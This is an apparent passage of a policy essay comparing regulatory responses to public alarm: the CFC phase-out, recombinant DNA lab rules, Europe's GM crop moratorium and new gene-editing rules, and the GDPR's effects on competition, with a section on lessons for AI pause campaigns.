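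A profitable substitute doesn't always speed up a phase-out, either. Once DuPont and its French competitor Elf Atochem were selling HCFCs, they had a reason to defend these chemicals, although HCFCs also damage the ozone layer. A technical panel concluded in 1995 that developed countries could phase out HCFCs by 2015, but at too high a cost. Governments chose 2020, with another ten years for servicing existing equipment. Aerosol makers gave up CFCs quickly because they had a cheap alternative, even though DuPont earned nothing from the switch.

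The CFC phase-out supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a few large producers dropped their opposition to a useful rule partly because they could profit from it. They did so only after public alarm and the threat of American law had made the old business look insecure. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that climate policy would go as smoothly. Fewer than six major companies dominated the market for CFC substitutes, and the cost of switching was spread thinly across many users, whereas the costs of preventing climate change would fall heavily on particular industries.

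## Genetic engineering: laboratory rules in 1976 and Europe's crop moratorium in 1998

In 1974, a group of American biologists warned about their own experiments. They could now cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and grow the combination, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. This technique is the basis of genetic engineering, and it led to a public backlash against laboratories in the United States in the 1970s and against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe in the 1990s. American officials relaxed their rules within four years, as the danger began to look small. European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, and most of the strict system that followed is still in force.

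### The scientists' pause and the 1976 guidelines

On July 26, 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking researchers to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species lacked. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. *Trust in Science* also lists bacterial toxins among the concerns. Some of the viruses could cause cancer, and the usual host bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. Scientists could not rule out that an altered strain would escape and spread, though they had no example of this.

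In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the likely danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. According to Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, the guidelines set a required level of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare described four physical levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, one designed for dangerous germs. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outdoors. The guidelines ruled out any release of engineered organisms into the environment.

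The guidelines were deliberately strict at first. The officials responsible for them wanted to relax containment only if evidence changed the estimate of risk, and to review the rules at least once a year.

The guidelines applied only to researchers who received NIH money. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to cover everyone else, including private companies, and Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the work. Many scientists lobbied against the bills. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, and none became law.

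New evidence helped the scientists' case. *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in most experiments, had lived in laboratories for decades. Tests showed that it survived poorly in the human gut and was very hard to turn into a dangerous germ.

Revising the guidelines still took some effort. Donald Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls a joke telegram "from the Vatican" celebrating a new version in December 1978. The NIH's advisory committee gained 14 members that month, including six who were not biologists. The committee debated proposed changes in public before the NIH director decided on them. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

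### The Cambridge ordinance

The best-known public backlash was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for genetic engineering. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a ban. Residents packed City Hall for a hearing in June 1976, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. On July 7 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the halt by three months.

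The council also asked for a citizens' review board. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager rejected a mix of supporters and opponents because he thought it would encourage antagonism. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician, and none of them had experience in biology research. According to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury. In December they agreed that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some local additions.

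The Cambridge City Council made these recommendations law in February 1977. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city Biohazards Committee and train all their staff. The Harvard Crimson reported that even Vellucci voted for the ordinance in the end.

At least one later addition was less sensible. When councillors debated the rules for private companies in 1981, they required laboratories to be "totally and completely free" of rodents and insects. The Harvard Crimson reported that the former chairman of the review board told them this was impossible.

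The city also made its ordinance easier to update as the science changed. By 1993, the ordinance took its definition of recombinant DNA from outside guidelines, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022). If those guidelines change and the city's health commissioner does not act within sixty days, the change counts as approved.

The laboratory rules responded to a reasonable suspicion that turned out to be mostly wrong, so they probably prevented little harm. The burden was also small, since Cambridge lost six months of some experiments and universities had to pay for better laboratories. The rules had no established rival to protect, because recombinant DNA was not yet replacing anyone's product. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance did not keep companies away.

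### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

The first large shipments of American GM crops reached Europe in 1996. That March, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans. The disease damaged trust in officials who vouched for food safety, though it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. The news in February 1997 that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, added to public unease. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

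Campaigners destroyed test crops, blocked ships and pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland dropped them in March 1998, and other large European chains followed by the spring of 1999. By then, several governments had banned crops that the EU had approved. The EU approved no new GM crops from 1998, and five governments announced in June 1999 that they would keep blocking them. Sheldon (2004), in *Europe's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology*, describes this announcement as the point when the Council of the EU formalized the moratorium, although the Council never passed a law to create one.

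Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* found that Europeans still supported medical uses of genetic engineering while they turned against GM food. People with diabetes could see the benefit of insulin from engineered bacteria, but GM maize offered shoppers little except a slightly lower price. Safety was only part of the complaint. DW's *EU-US Rift Remains Over Biotech Food* lists fears about allergens and antibiotic resistance alongside the fear that gene patents would give multinational companies control of basic foods.

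The EU rewrote its rules before it lifted the moratorium. A 2001 directive covered the release of GM organisms into the environment. Two 2003 regulations covered the approval of GM food and animal feed, and required companies to label GM products and trace them through the supply chain. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a type of GM maize.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. Johnson and Hanrahan (2005) report in *Agricultural Biotechnology* that American corn growers were losing about $300 million in exports a year. In 2006 the organization's panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay but did not decide whether the crops were safe.

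The end of the moratorium made little difference to what European farmers planted. GM varieties now cover 93 percent of maize land and 96 percent of soybean land in the United States. In the EU they cover less than 1 percent of maize land and no soybean land.

### The evidence on health and the environment

In 2010 the European Commission summed up 25 years of EU-funded research from more than 130 projects and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies and found no good evidence that the GM crops on sale were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not, and found no difference suggesting that GM food caused disease.

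In *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015) likewise write that most analyses found GM food no less safe than traditional food. They add that GM crops save lives by reducing farmers' exposure to pesticides.

Critics reply that researchers have not looked hard enough. A Greenpeace expert told DW there was little research on the risks to health or the environment. Others point out that companies produce much of the safety data, that few feeding studies last for years, and that findings about existing crops don't show that future ones will be safe. The last point is correct, and the National Academies committee accepted it by recommending that regulators judge each new plant by its traits. Comparing disease in whole populations could also miss a small effect, but a large danger to health would probably have shown up by now.

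The environmental evidence is less reassuring. Many GM crops can survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray the whole field. Weeds evolved resistance, which the National Academies committee called a major agricultural problem. Scientists also disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. Limits on how farmers use weedkillers would address both problems more directly than a halt to all GM crops, which also blocks crops that need less spraying.

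### Did Europe's pesticide makers benefit?

In 2007, the economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman proposed a commercial explanation for Europe's policy. Crops that produce their own insecticide reduce farmers' need to buy it. Zilberman and colleagues report that sales of farm chemicals fell by about 10 percent around 2000, and that farmers spent the money on GM seed with pest-control traits instead. Many of the chemical companies that lost sales were European, while most GM seed producers were American. The established pesticide makers therefore stood to gain if European governments kept the new seed out.

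This is good evidence of a motive, but weaker evidence of a cause. Some of Europe's biggest chemical companies were also GM companies. Around 2000, Monsanto and two European companies, Syngenta and Aventis, together held about half the GM seed market. GM seed could also help sell chemicals, since Monsanto made the weedkiller that its most popular crops could survive. The industry campaigned openly for GM food, and Monsanto alone spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998. Zilberman and colleagues themselves call the pesticide makers' losses one contributing factor, and give much of the credit to environmental groups and worried voters.

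The moratorium fits poorly with Stigler's theory that concentrated industries usually defeat a scattered public. According to a 2010 US National Research Council report, biotechnology companies received 20 to 70 percent of the economic gains from GM crops, and consumers received 10 to 40 percent. Each company had far more at stake than any shopper, but the companies still lost. Shoppers who opposed GM food gave up very little by doing so.

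Expensive approvals may have helped the GM industry's leading firms more than the industry's rivals. In a 2011 industry survey, the average cost of developing a new GM trait was $136 million, including about $35 million to meet regulations around the world. That $35 million comes to $3.50 a hectare when spread over 10 million hectares of maize, but $175 a hectare for a vegetable grown on 200,000 hectares. This helps explain why companies have concentrated on cotton, maize, rapeseed and soybeans, although Zilberman and colleagues say that hundreds of traits are available for other uses.

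Regulation was only one reason a few companies came to dominate the seed industry. Developing a crop required techniques patented by many different owners. Negotiating with all of them was expensive, so companies bought each other. The industry also became concentrated in the United States, where approval was easier.

Europe's policy did other harm. The number of field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because activists kept destroying them, and companies moved research abroad. European farmers also kept using some pesticides that GM crops could have replaced. Zilberman and colleagues suggest that Europe influenced African governments, most of which have practically banned GM crops. If so, poor farmers may have lost the most. In India, by one estimate they cite, insect-resistant cotton raised farmers' profits by 25 percent.

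### The EU's new rules on gene-edited plants

Older GM methods usually insert genes from a species that could not breed with the crop. Newer methods, which EU law calls new genomic techniques, can make a small change to a plant's own DNA or add a gene from a related plant. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict 2001 directive covered plants made by such methods. In 2021 the European Commission concluded in a study that the law did not suit these plants, partly because laboratory tests cannot always distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one.

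On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted a looser regulation. The European Commission says it came into force on July 16, 2026 but will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GM rules. The table is based on the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
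| Type of plant | A limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Before sale | Authorities check that the plant qualifies | Full risk assessment and authorization |
| Labels | On seed bags only, with a public list of varieties | On products throughout the supply chain |
| Organic farming | Banned, but accidental traces are acceptable | Banned |

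Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the edit. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) explains that such plants can lead to resistant weeds or harm pollinators. This rule matches the evidence better than the moratorium did, because it puts the strictest checks on the traits with the clearest risks. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the older law.

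Businesses disagree about the new regulation. Some established companies wanted it, as Euroseeds' *Coalition of 30 agri-food organisations welcomes adoption of EU NGT Regulation* (2026) shows. Slovakia has challenged it in the EU's highest court, and Austria's GM-free food producers support the challenge in ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026). Several farm businesses and associations also sued to annul it on September 21, according to taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* (2026). One of them was Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, a German association of organic plant breeders, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*.

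GM-free producers have a commercial interest in strict rules, since labels on competing products help them charge more for their own. They also have a reasonable complaint that if food from edited plants carries no label and laboratories can't detect the edits, they will struggle to guarantee that their products are GM-free.

Looser rules could also favour large companies. Critics quoted in GMWatch's *Review 606* fear that the law will lead to many more patents on seeds. Applicants must declare their patents, but the code of conduct on fair licensing is voluntary. Repealing a law born of backlash can evidently provoke a smaller backlash. *Review 606* also reports that in June 2026 the High Court in London ruled against the British government's decision to drop compulsory labelling and tracing for gene-edited organisms.

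### Why the American rules were easier to change

The NIH's director could decide to relax its guidelines. In the EU, national governments vote on each crop's approval and need a large majority to decide. Across 50 GM crops, they reached that majority once in 61 committee votes and never in 57 votes at the next stage, which left the decision to the Commission. The votes depended largely on which country was voting, so new evidence about a particular crop was unlikely to change the result. Changing the law was also slow. The EU adopted a new regulation almost eight years after the 2018 court ruling, and the regulation will not apply until ten years after it.

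The failure of the bills in Congress may have helped American researchers, because a law based on the fears of 1977 would have been harder to revise than an agency's guidelines.

The crop dispute also involved questions that no experiment could settle, such as whether a few companies should own patents on staple crops and whether it was right to alter plants in this way. In the laboratory dispute, researchers could test whether K-12 survived in the gut. Europe's restrictions gave GM-free businesses a reason to defend them, while nobody's income depended on the rules for P3 laboratories.

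The NIH could easily revise its rules, so it might have relaxed them too soon if the hazard had been real but slow to appear. It also had a reason to be lenient, because it was funding the research it regulated.

### The crop protests as a model for an AI pause

Europe's crop protesters won their moratorium without a disaster to cite, which interests people who want to halt the development of advanced AI. A 2023 study for a summer programme of the Existential Risk Alliance, a research group, examined whether protests could lead the United States to pause AI development unilaterally. Its author spent 70 to 80 hours researching the history of GM crops and another ten researching protest movements, and surveyed six historians.

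The study found some reasons for optimism. Small protests had attracted a lot of attention, and public opinion had changed within three years. The events that triggered this change, such as mad cow disease, did not have to involve the technology. The main obstacle was a lack of political allies. Green parties had belonged to several European governments in the late 1990s, while in 2023 no party in power supported an AI pause. The study also expressed doubt that boycotts would work as well as they had with supermarkets, since AI companies were less dependent on short-term profits.

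The author was fairly confident about the crop history but less confident about its lessons for AI, and disclosed having joined several AI protests. Six historians are also a small sample. The author noted that GM crops had little geopolitical importance, whereas governments already described AI as a race between the United States and China.

The author deliberately did not assess whether a pause would be desirable, so the crop case is a poor guide to good policy, even if it shows campaigners how to win. The author advised AI protesters to emphasize injustice, because reasoned arguments about risk rarely mobilize people. But a campaign that succeeds without persuading people about a particular risk may produce a law that does little to reduce it. When a reader objected that Europe's restrictions on GM crops had been a mistake, the author agreed that Europe had over-regulated them.

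## Data privacy: surveillance revelations and Europe's GDPR

Technology companies were successfully weakening the bill that became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, until June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US government. The public was angry mainly about government spying, but its anger saved a bill that mainly regulates businesses. The mad cow disease scandal similarly changed the politics of GM crops, a separate issue.

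### How the Snowden leaks changed the bill

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace a 1995 law. Companies would need people's explicit consent to collect their data, and regulators could fine a company up to 2 percent of its worldwide income. Privacy groups welcomed the proposal. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes the lobbying campaign against it. A former member of the European Parliament with 15 years' experience led Facebook's team, and American officials warned that the law would slow trade and cost jobs.

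By May 2013 the parliamentary committee in charge had received more than 3,000 amendments. Jan Albrecht, the Green politician steering the bill, said more than 80 percent of the amendments suggested by outsiders came from companies. He feared Parliament was only watering down the existing law. On June 6 Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, promised only that protection would not fall below the 1995 level.

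The next day, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme that collected data from the servers of Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies. Rossi searched leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. The companies now had to distance themselves from the American government, which had been helping them lobby. Leading conservatives, whose group had turned against the bill, called for a clause against NSA surveillance. The committee approved a stronger version that autumn by 48 votes to 1. In March 2014, 621 members of Parliament voted for it and fewer than a dozen against.

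Such a sudden reversal is hard to explain without Snowden's leaks. But the leaks saved a strict proposal that officials had already written, and they might have achieved much less if the Commission had started with a weak one.

John Higgins, the head of the trade group DigitalEurope, complained that the leaks showed that governments were the biggest threat to privacy. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the GDPR could not stop American intelligence agencies from spying. At best, it could reduce the data that companies held for the agencies to collect.

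### What the law required

The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016, and it took effect on May 25, 2018. It defines personal data broadly enough to include a device's internet address and the identifiers in cookies, the small files websites use to recognize visitors. A company must limit the personal data it handles and have a legal basis for using it, such as consent. Consent is valid only if people actively agree after seeing what the data is for and which companies will receive it.

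The GDPR gave people rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their data. Companies must report data breaches to regulators and the people affected. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. Foreign companies that serve Europeans are also liable.

### Websites and their outside vendors

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and load videos. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts these vendors, often sending them an identifier, so researchers can see which vendors a site uses. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, posing as a visitor from France. In the days before the GDPR took effect, the average site used 14.5 vendors.

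| Change since just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | down 15% | almost none |
| Advertising vendors per site | down 24% | down 6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | up 17% | up 1% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | up 25% | up 6% |

To measure concentration, Johnson and colleagues squared each vendor's percentage share of all the links between sites and vendors and added the results. Suppose four vendors have 40, 30, 20 and 10 links. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If sites drop the smallest vendor, the index rises to about 3,580, even though no vendor has gained a customer.

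Much the same happened in May 2018. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one of them, kept Google's in 98.9 percent of cases. Sites choosing between Facebook and another social media vendor in the same way kept Facebook in 87 percent of cases. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6 percent.

The figures show how many sites used each vendor, not how much it earned, so Google and Facebook may have had a larger share of a smaller market. The study also had no comparison group, because the law applied to sites around the world. But three-quarters of the drop in vendors came within days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another cause that fits that timing.

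### Why the law favoured the largest companies

A site owner who wanted to reduce legal risk had to choose which vendors to drop. Large vendors often had better products and were more likely to have lawyers who could make sure those products complied. Dropping a small vendor therefore cost the site less money and removed more legal uncertainty.

The penalties may have made sites especially cautious. Sites with only a few European visitors cut more vendors than those with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A company that earns 5 percent of its revenue in Europe could be fined 4 percent of its total revenue, which is most of what it earns there in a year.

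Large companies could also spread the cost of compliance over more users, as with the testing programme in the earlier example. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 650 German app developers for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. Of these, 85 percent mentioned administrative burdens, and some mentioned paying for legal advice and data protection officers.

Consent requests may favor large companies in the long run, but they do not explain much of the rise in concentration in 2018. Economists had predicted that large companies would also find it easier to get consent, and sites might prefer to list vendors that visitors recognize. But concentration rose by about the same amount on sites that used a tool for cookie notices and consent requests as on sites without one, and many sites contacted their vendors before visitors had responded.

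Google and Facebook did not need to plan this outcome. They had lobbied against the GDPR, then gained market share because it raised their rivals' costs, or at least made those rivals look risky. Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the law because its main beneficiaries tried to weaken it.

### Did the advantage last?

By the end of 2018, sites used as many vendors as before the GDPR, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. The main exception was advertising, the category that regulators had criticized most.

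Weak enforcement was probably one reason. In a survey of 30 national data regulators, 21 said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Regulators did not fine anyone in the website and vendor industry until the end of 2020, so sites had little reason to remain cautious. The market was also growing. Sites had added about 6 percent more vendors in the year before the GDPR, and if that growth had continued, the average site would have had about 15 by December 2018, only slightly more than it actually had.

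Concentration rose under the GDPR because sites stopped sharing data with smaller vendors. It fell again as sites resumed sharing, so the recovery in competition is only partly good news.

### Apps and start-ups

Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent. Because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, fewer launches also mean fewer successful apps. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. The economists estimated that the GDPR would eventually reduce the value users got from apps, beyond what they paid, by 32 percent.

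Computer scientists at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that most of the missing apps disappeared because of Google's own cleanup, not the GDPR. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it carried out its app store's first large purge of outdated ones. More than 100,000 apps disappeared on one day in March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

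This is a strong objection to the estimate of how many apps the law removed, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps. Launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. The decline began before May 2018, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because the app market was already slowing.

In the German survey, one in seven developers said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The GDPR clearly discouraged some apps, but the estimated 32 percent loss is probably too high because, like Peltzman's estimate for medicines, it is based on the assumption that the law caused the entire decline.

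The third study, Jia, Jin and Wagman's *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021), compared venture deals in the EU, the United States and other countries from 2014 to 2019. After May 2018, EU technology companies had 26 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones. The gap was largest in the first six months. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the gap was 31 percent for companies that relied more on data and 30 percent for those less than three years old.

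A relative fall doesn't necessarily mean European investment shrank. If European deals had stayed at 100 a month while American deals rose from 100 to 135, the result would have been the same. But an American boom would not easily explain why the gap was widest for the companies most exposed to the GDPR, so the law probably caused at least some of the gap.

Foreign investors' deals with EU companies fell by 22 percent relative to the American trend, compared with 12 percent for investors from the company's own country. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors better understood the rules and their enforcement. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), Jin, Leccese and colleagues found that established American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or invest alone. This could affect competition with Google and Facebook, because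 foreign investors often bring contacts and expertise as well as money.

### The evidence that privacy improved

Companies did collect less data in some respects. Sites still used fewer advertising vendors at the end of 2018, and Play Store apps became less likely to ask for sensitive information such as a user's location or contacts. Janßen and colleagues note that the change in apps partly continued an earlier trend.

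People have also benefited from their new rights in ways that cookie counts don't measure. Uber drivers have requested their data from the company to defend their rights as workers, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*.

By April 2022, European regulators had issued 1,054 GDPR fines worth more than €1.6 billion, including €225 million for WhatsApp. The French regulator also issued cookie fines of €100 million to Google and €35 million to Amazon in December 2020, and of €150 million to Google and €60 million to Facebook in January 2022. These fines show that regulators were willing to act against the largest platforms, but not how much harm the fines prevented.

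Privacy gains are harder to measure than market shares. A researcher can count how many sites use Google, but the benefit of privacy is often a harm that didn't happen, such as a leak of medical records. Most people never learn which companies have their data, so they can't report an improvement. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of losses to app users leaves out any privacy benefit that users don't notice.

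Breach reports and consent figures can be misleading measures of the GDPR's benefit. The law requires companies to report breaches, so the number of reports could rise even if breaches became rarer. Consent figures are also unreliable, because many sites offered an easy "OK" button and hid the option to refuse behind another menu. Existing studies can therefore measure much of the law's cost but hardly any of its benefit, which makes the law look worse than it may be.

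The vendor study also suggests that GDPR may have reduced one privacy risk while increasing another. In the first week, concentration rose by 19 percent among vendors that probably used personal data, but by only 6 percent among the others. A large company may protect data better than a dozen small ones, but it can also combine the data into a much more detailed profile, and PRISM had collected its data from large companies of this kind.

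### The EU's plans to simplify the law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Its supporters expect it to save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. Europe's data protection authorities objected.

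National governments agreed on their own version on October 21, 2026, which White describes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would keep the existing definition of personal data and let websites use some cookies without consent, including those that measure audiences or keep a device secure. Companies could use some sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its position. By October, its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

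Business and privacy groups have both criticized the governments' version. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the governments are retreating from simplification. The Austrian privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the changes a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. In November a coalition of rights groups asked lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

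Looser rules would not necessarily help small companies catch up, because permission to train AI on personal data is worth most to companies that already have a lot of it, such as the large platforms. Exemptions based on size would address fixed costs more directly. In November 2026 the European Parliament approved a separate package that makes companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and up to €200 million in turnover eligible for some of the regulatory relief previously reserved for smaller businesses. National governments still had to adopt it formally, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

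## What the historical cases show together

The table applies the four-question test to thirteen laws and official rules. Several entries simplify disputes between researchers.

| Law or rule | Was the hazard real? | Did the rule reduce it? | Who gained commercially? | What new risks did it create? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US margarine tax, 1886 | Fraud yes, poisoning no | Little, and the tax made fraud more profitable | Dairy farmers | Smuggled, uninspected margarine under Canada's stricter law |
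| US meat inspection, 1891 | Yes | For foreign buyers | Large packers | Condemned meat sold to Americans |
| US meat inspection, 1906 | Yes | Yes, for meat crossing state lines | Large packers, until the 1920s | Probably worse meat sold within states |
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Yes | More for food than for medicine | Food makers that worked with the government | Possibly misplaced trust in medicines |
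| US drug safety review, 1938 | Yes | Yes | No clear evidence | Some delay to new drugs |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Yes | Partly | Large drug companies, compared with small ones | Useful drugs arriving late or never |
| US laboratory rules for recombinant DNA, 1976–77 | Mostly not | There was little to reduce | Nobody | Short delays to research |
| US ban on CFC sprays, 1978 | Yes | For a few years | Foreign CFC producers | None known |
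| US halt to new reactor licences after 1979 | Yes, but accidents were rare | Uncertain | Probably coal and gas producers | More air pollution |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Possibly DuPont | Warming from HFCs, and smuggling |
| Europe's GM crop moratorium, 1998 | Resistant weeds yes, illness no | No known health benefit | GM-free producers, perhaps pesticide makers | Continued use of some pesticides |
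| German reactor closures, 2011 | Yes, but remote in Germany | Slightly | Coal plants | About 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution |
| GDPR, 2018 | Yes, but hard to measure | Partly | Google and Facebook, for a few months | Possibly more data in the hands of a few companies |

Most of these laws dealt with a real hazard. The clearest exception is the laboratory rules, because engineered bacteria turned out to be much less dangerous than scientists had feared. The public was also wrong about the health risks of margarine and GM food, although margarine fraud and resistant weeds were real problems.

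Nearly every law benefited some business, so a business's gain is weak evidence that a rule was bad. The margarine tax helped dairy farmers and did little for anyone else, but large meat packers also gained from the 1906 inspections, which kept diseased carcasses out of shops.

A more useful question is which kind of business gained. The margarine tax, the reactor closures and perhaps the GM moratorium helped established rivals of the new product. All three cut sales of that product and did little for public health. Meat inspection, the 1962 drug amendments and the GDPR helped leading firms in the regulated industry. These laws let companies keep selling if they met certain conditions, and they generally did more to address the hazard.

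The leading firms' gains also faded sooner. The big meat packers lost their extra market share in the 1920s, thousands of small drug companies eventually entered the industry, and concentration among website vendors had almost returned to its earlier level within seven months of the GDPR. The federal margarine tax lasted 64 years, and margarine makers could not escape it by improving their product, whereas a new meat packer could pass an inspection.

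The Montreal Protocol shows that phasing out a product can work. CFCs destroyed ozone however carefully companies made them, and the substitutes did less damage. Neither was true of nuclear power, since engineers could make reactors safer and the usual alternative was coal or gas.

### Five possible explanations

Three of the laws clearly reduced a serious hazard: the 1906 meat law, the 1938 drug law and the Montreal Protocol. Only one of five plausible explanations for why some laws worked better than others is consistent with every case.

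Of the thirteen laws, the ones that clearly worked all addressed a visible and measurable harm. Inspectors could count tuberculous cattle, investigators could count the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, and scientists could measure the ozone hole. Nobody could point to an illness caused by GM food or an injury from radiation at Three Mile Island. A measurable harm therefore looks necessary for a law to work, but it was not enough. Chemists could measure the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, yet most of those medicines stayed on sale after 1906.

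This result is partly circular, because researchers can't show that a law such as the GDPR reduced a harm they can't measure.

Regulation in these cases mostly worked better when an expert agency could revise the rules, but American nuclear power is an exception. The NIH soon relaxed its laboratory guidelines, and governments repeatedly tightened the ozone treaty. The margarine tax and Europe's GM rules could change only through new legislation, and both outlasted the evidence for them. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had plenty of expertise, made reactors far more expensive by changing its requirements during construction, so the timing of revisions matters too.

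The other three explanations do worse:

- **A draft bill waiting when the anger came.** Senator Beveridge wrote the 1906 meat bill after *The Jungle* appeared, and the most important part of the 1938 drug law was a late addition. Waiting drafts are better at explaining what a law contains, such as the 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work and the GDPR's rules for companies.
- **A profitable substitute.** This helped to end the use of CFCs, but meat inspection and drug safety review worked without one. In Germany, coal was a profitable substitute for nuclear power and made the outcome worse.
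- **An established rival with political power.** This explains the margarine tax well. It fails on Germany's reactor closures, which owed more to public fear than to coal companies. Distillers of straight whiskey had a lot of influence over the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which still improved food.

### How the public chooses which hazards to fear

Public anger can lead to laws only about hazards that people notice, and these are often not the ones that kill the most people. In one study, 40 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and 15 risk experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The League members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012) describes much the same disagreement decades later.

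The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues tried to explain such gaps. According to *Determining Risks with Statistics*, they asked people about the qualities of some 90 activities and technologies. People dreaded nuclear power and saw its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, unfairly distributed and potentially catastrophic. Cars killed far more people but raised few of these concerns. People considered dynamite deadly but fairly controllable. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic argued that well-intended safety policies may fail if officials don't understand how the public thinks about risk.

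People also tend to think a technology is safer if they find it useful, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). Europeans fit this pattern when they accepted engineered insulin but rejected GM maize. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue that psychological, social and cultural processes help explain why a risk that experts consider minor can cause great alarm. Mad cow disease may have set off such a process for GM crops.

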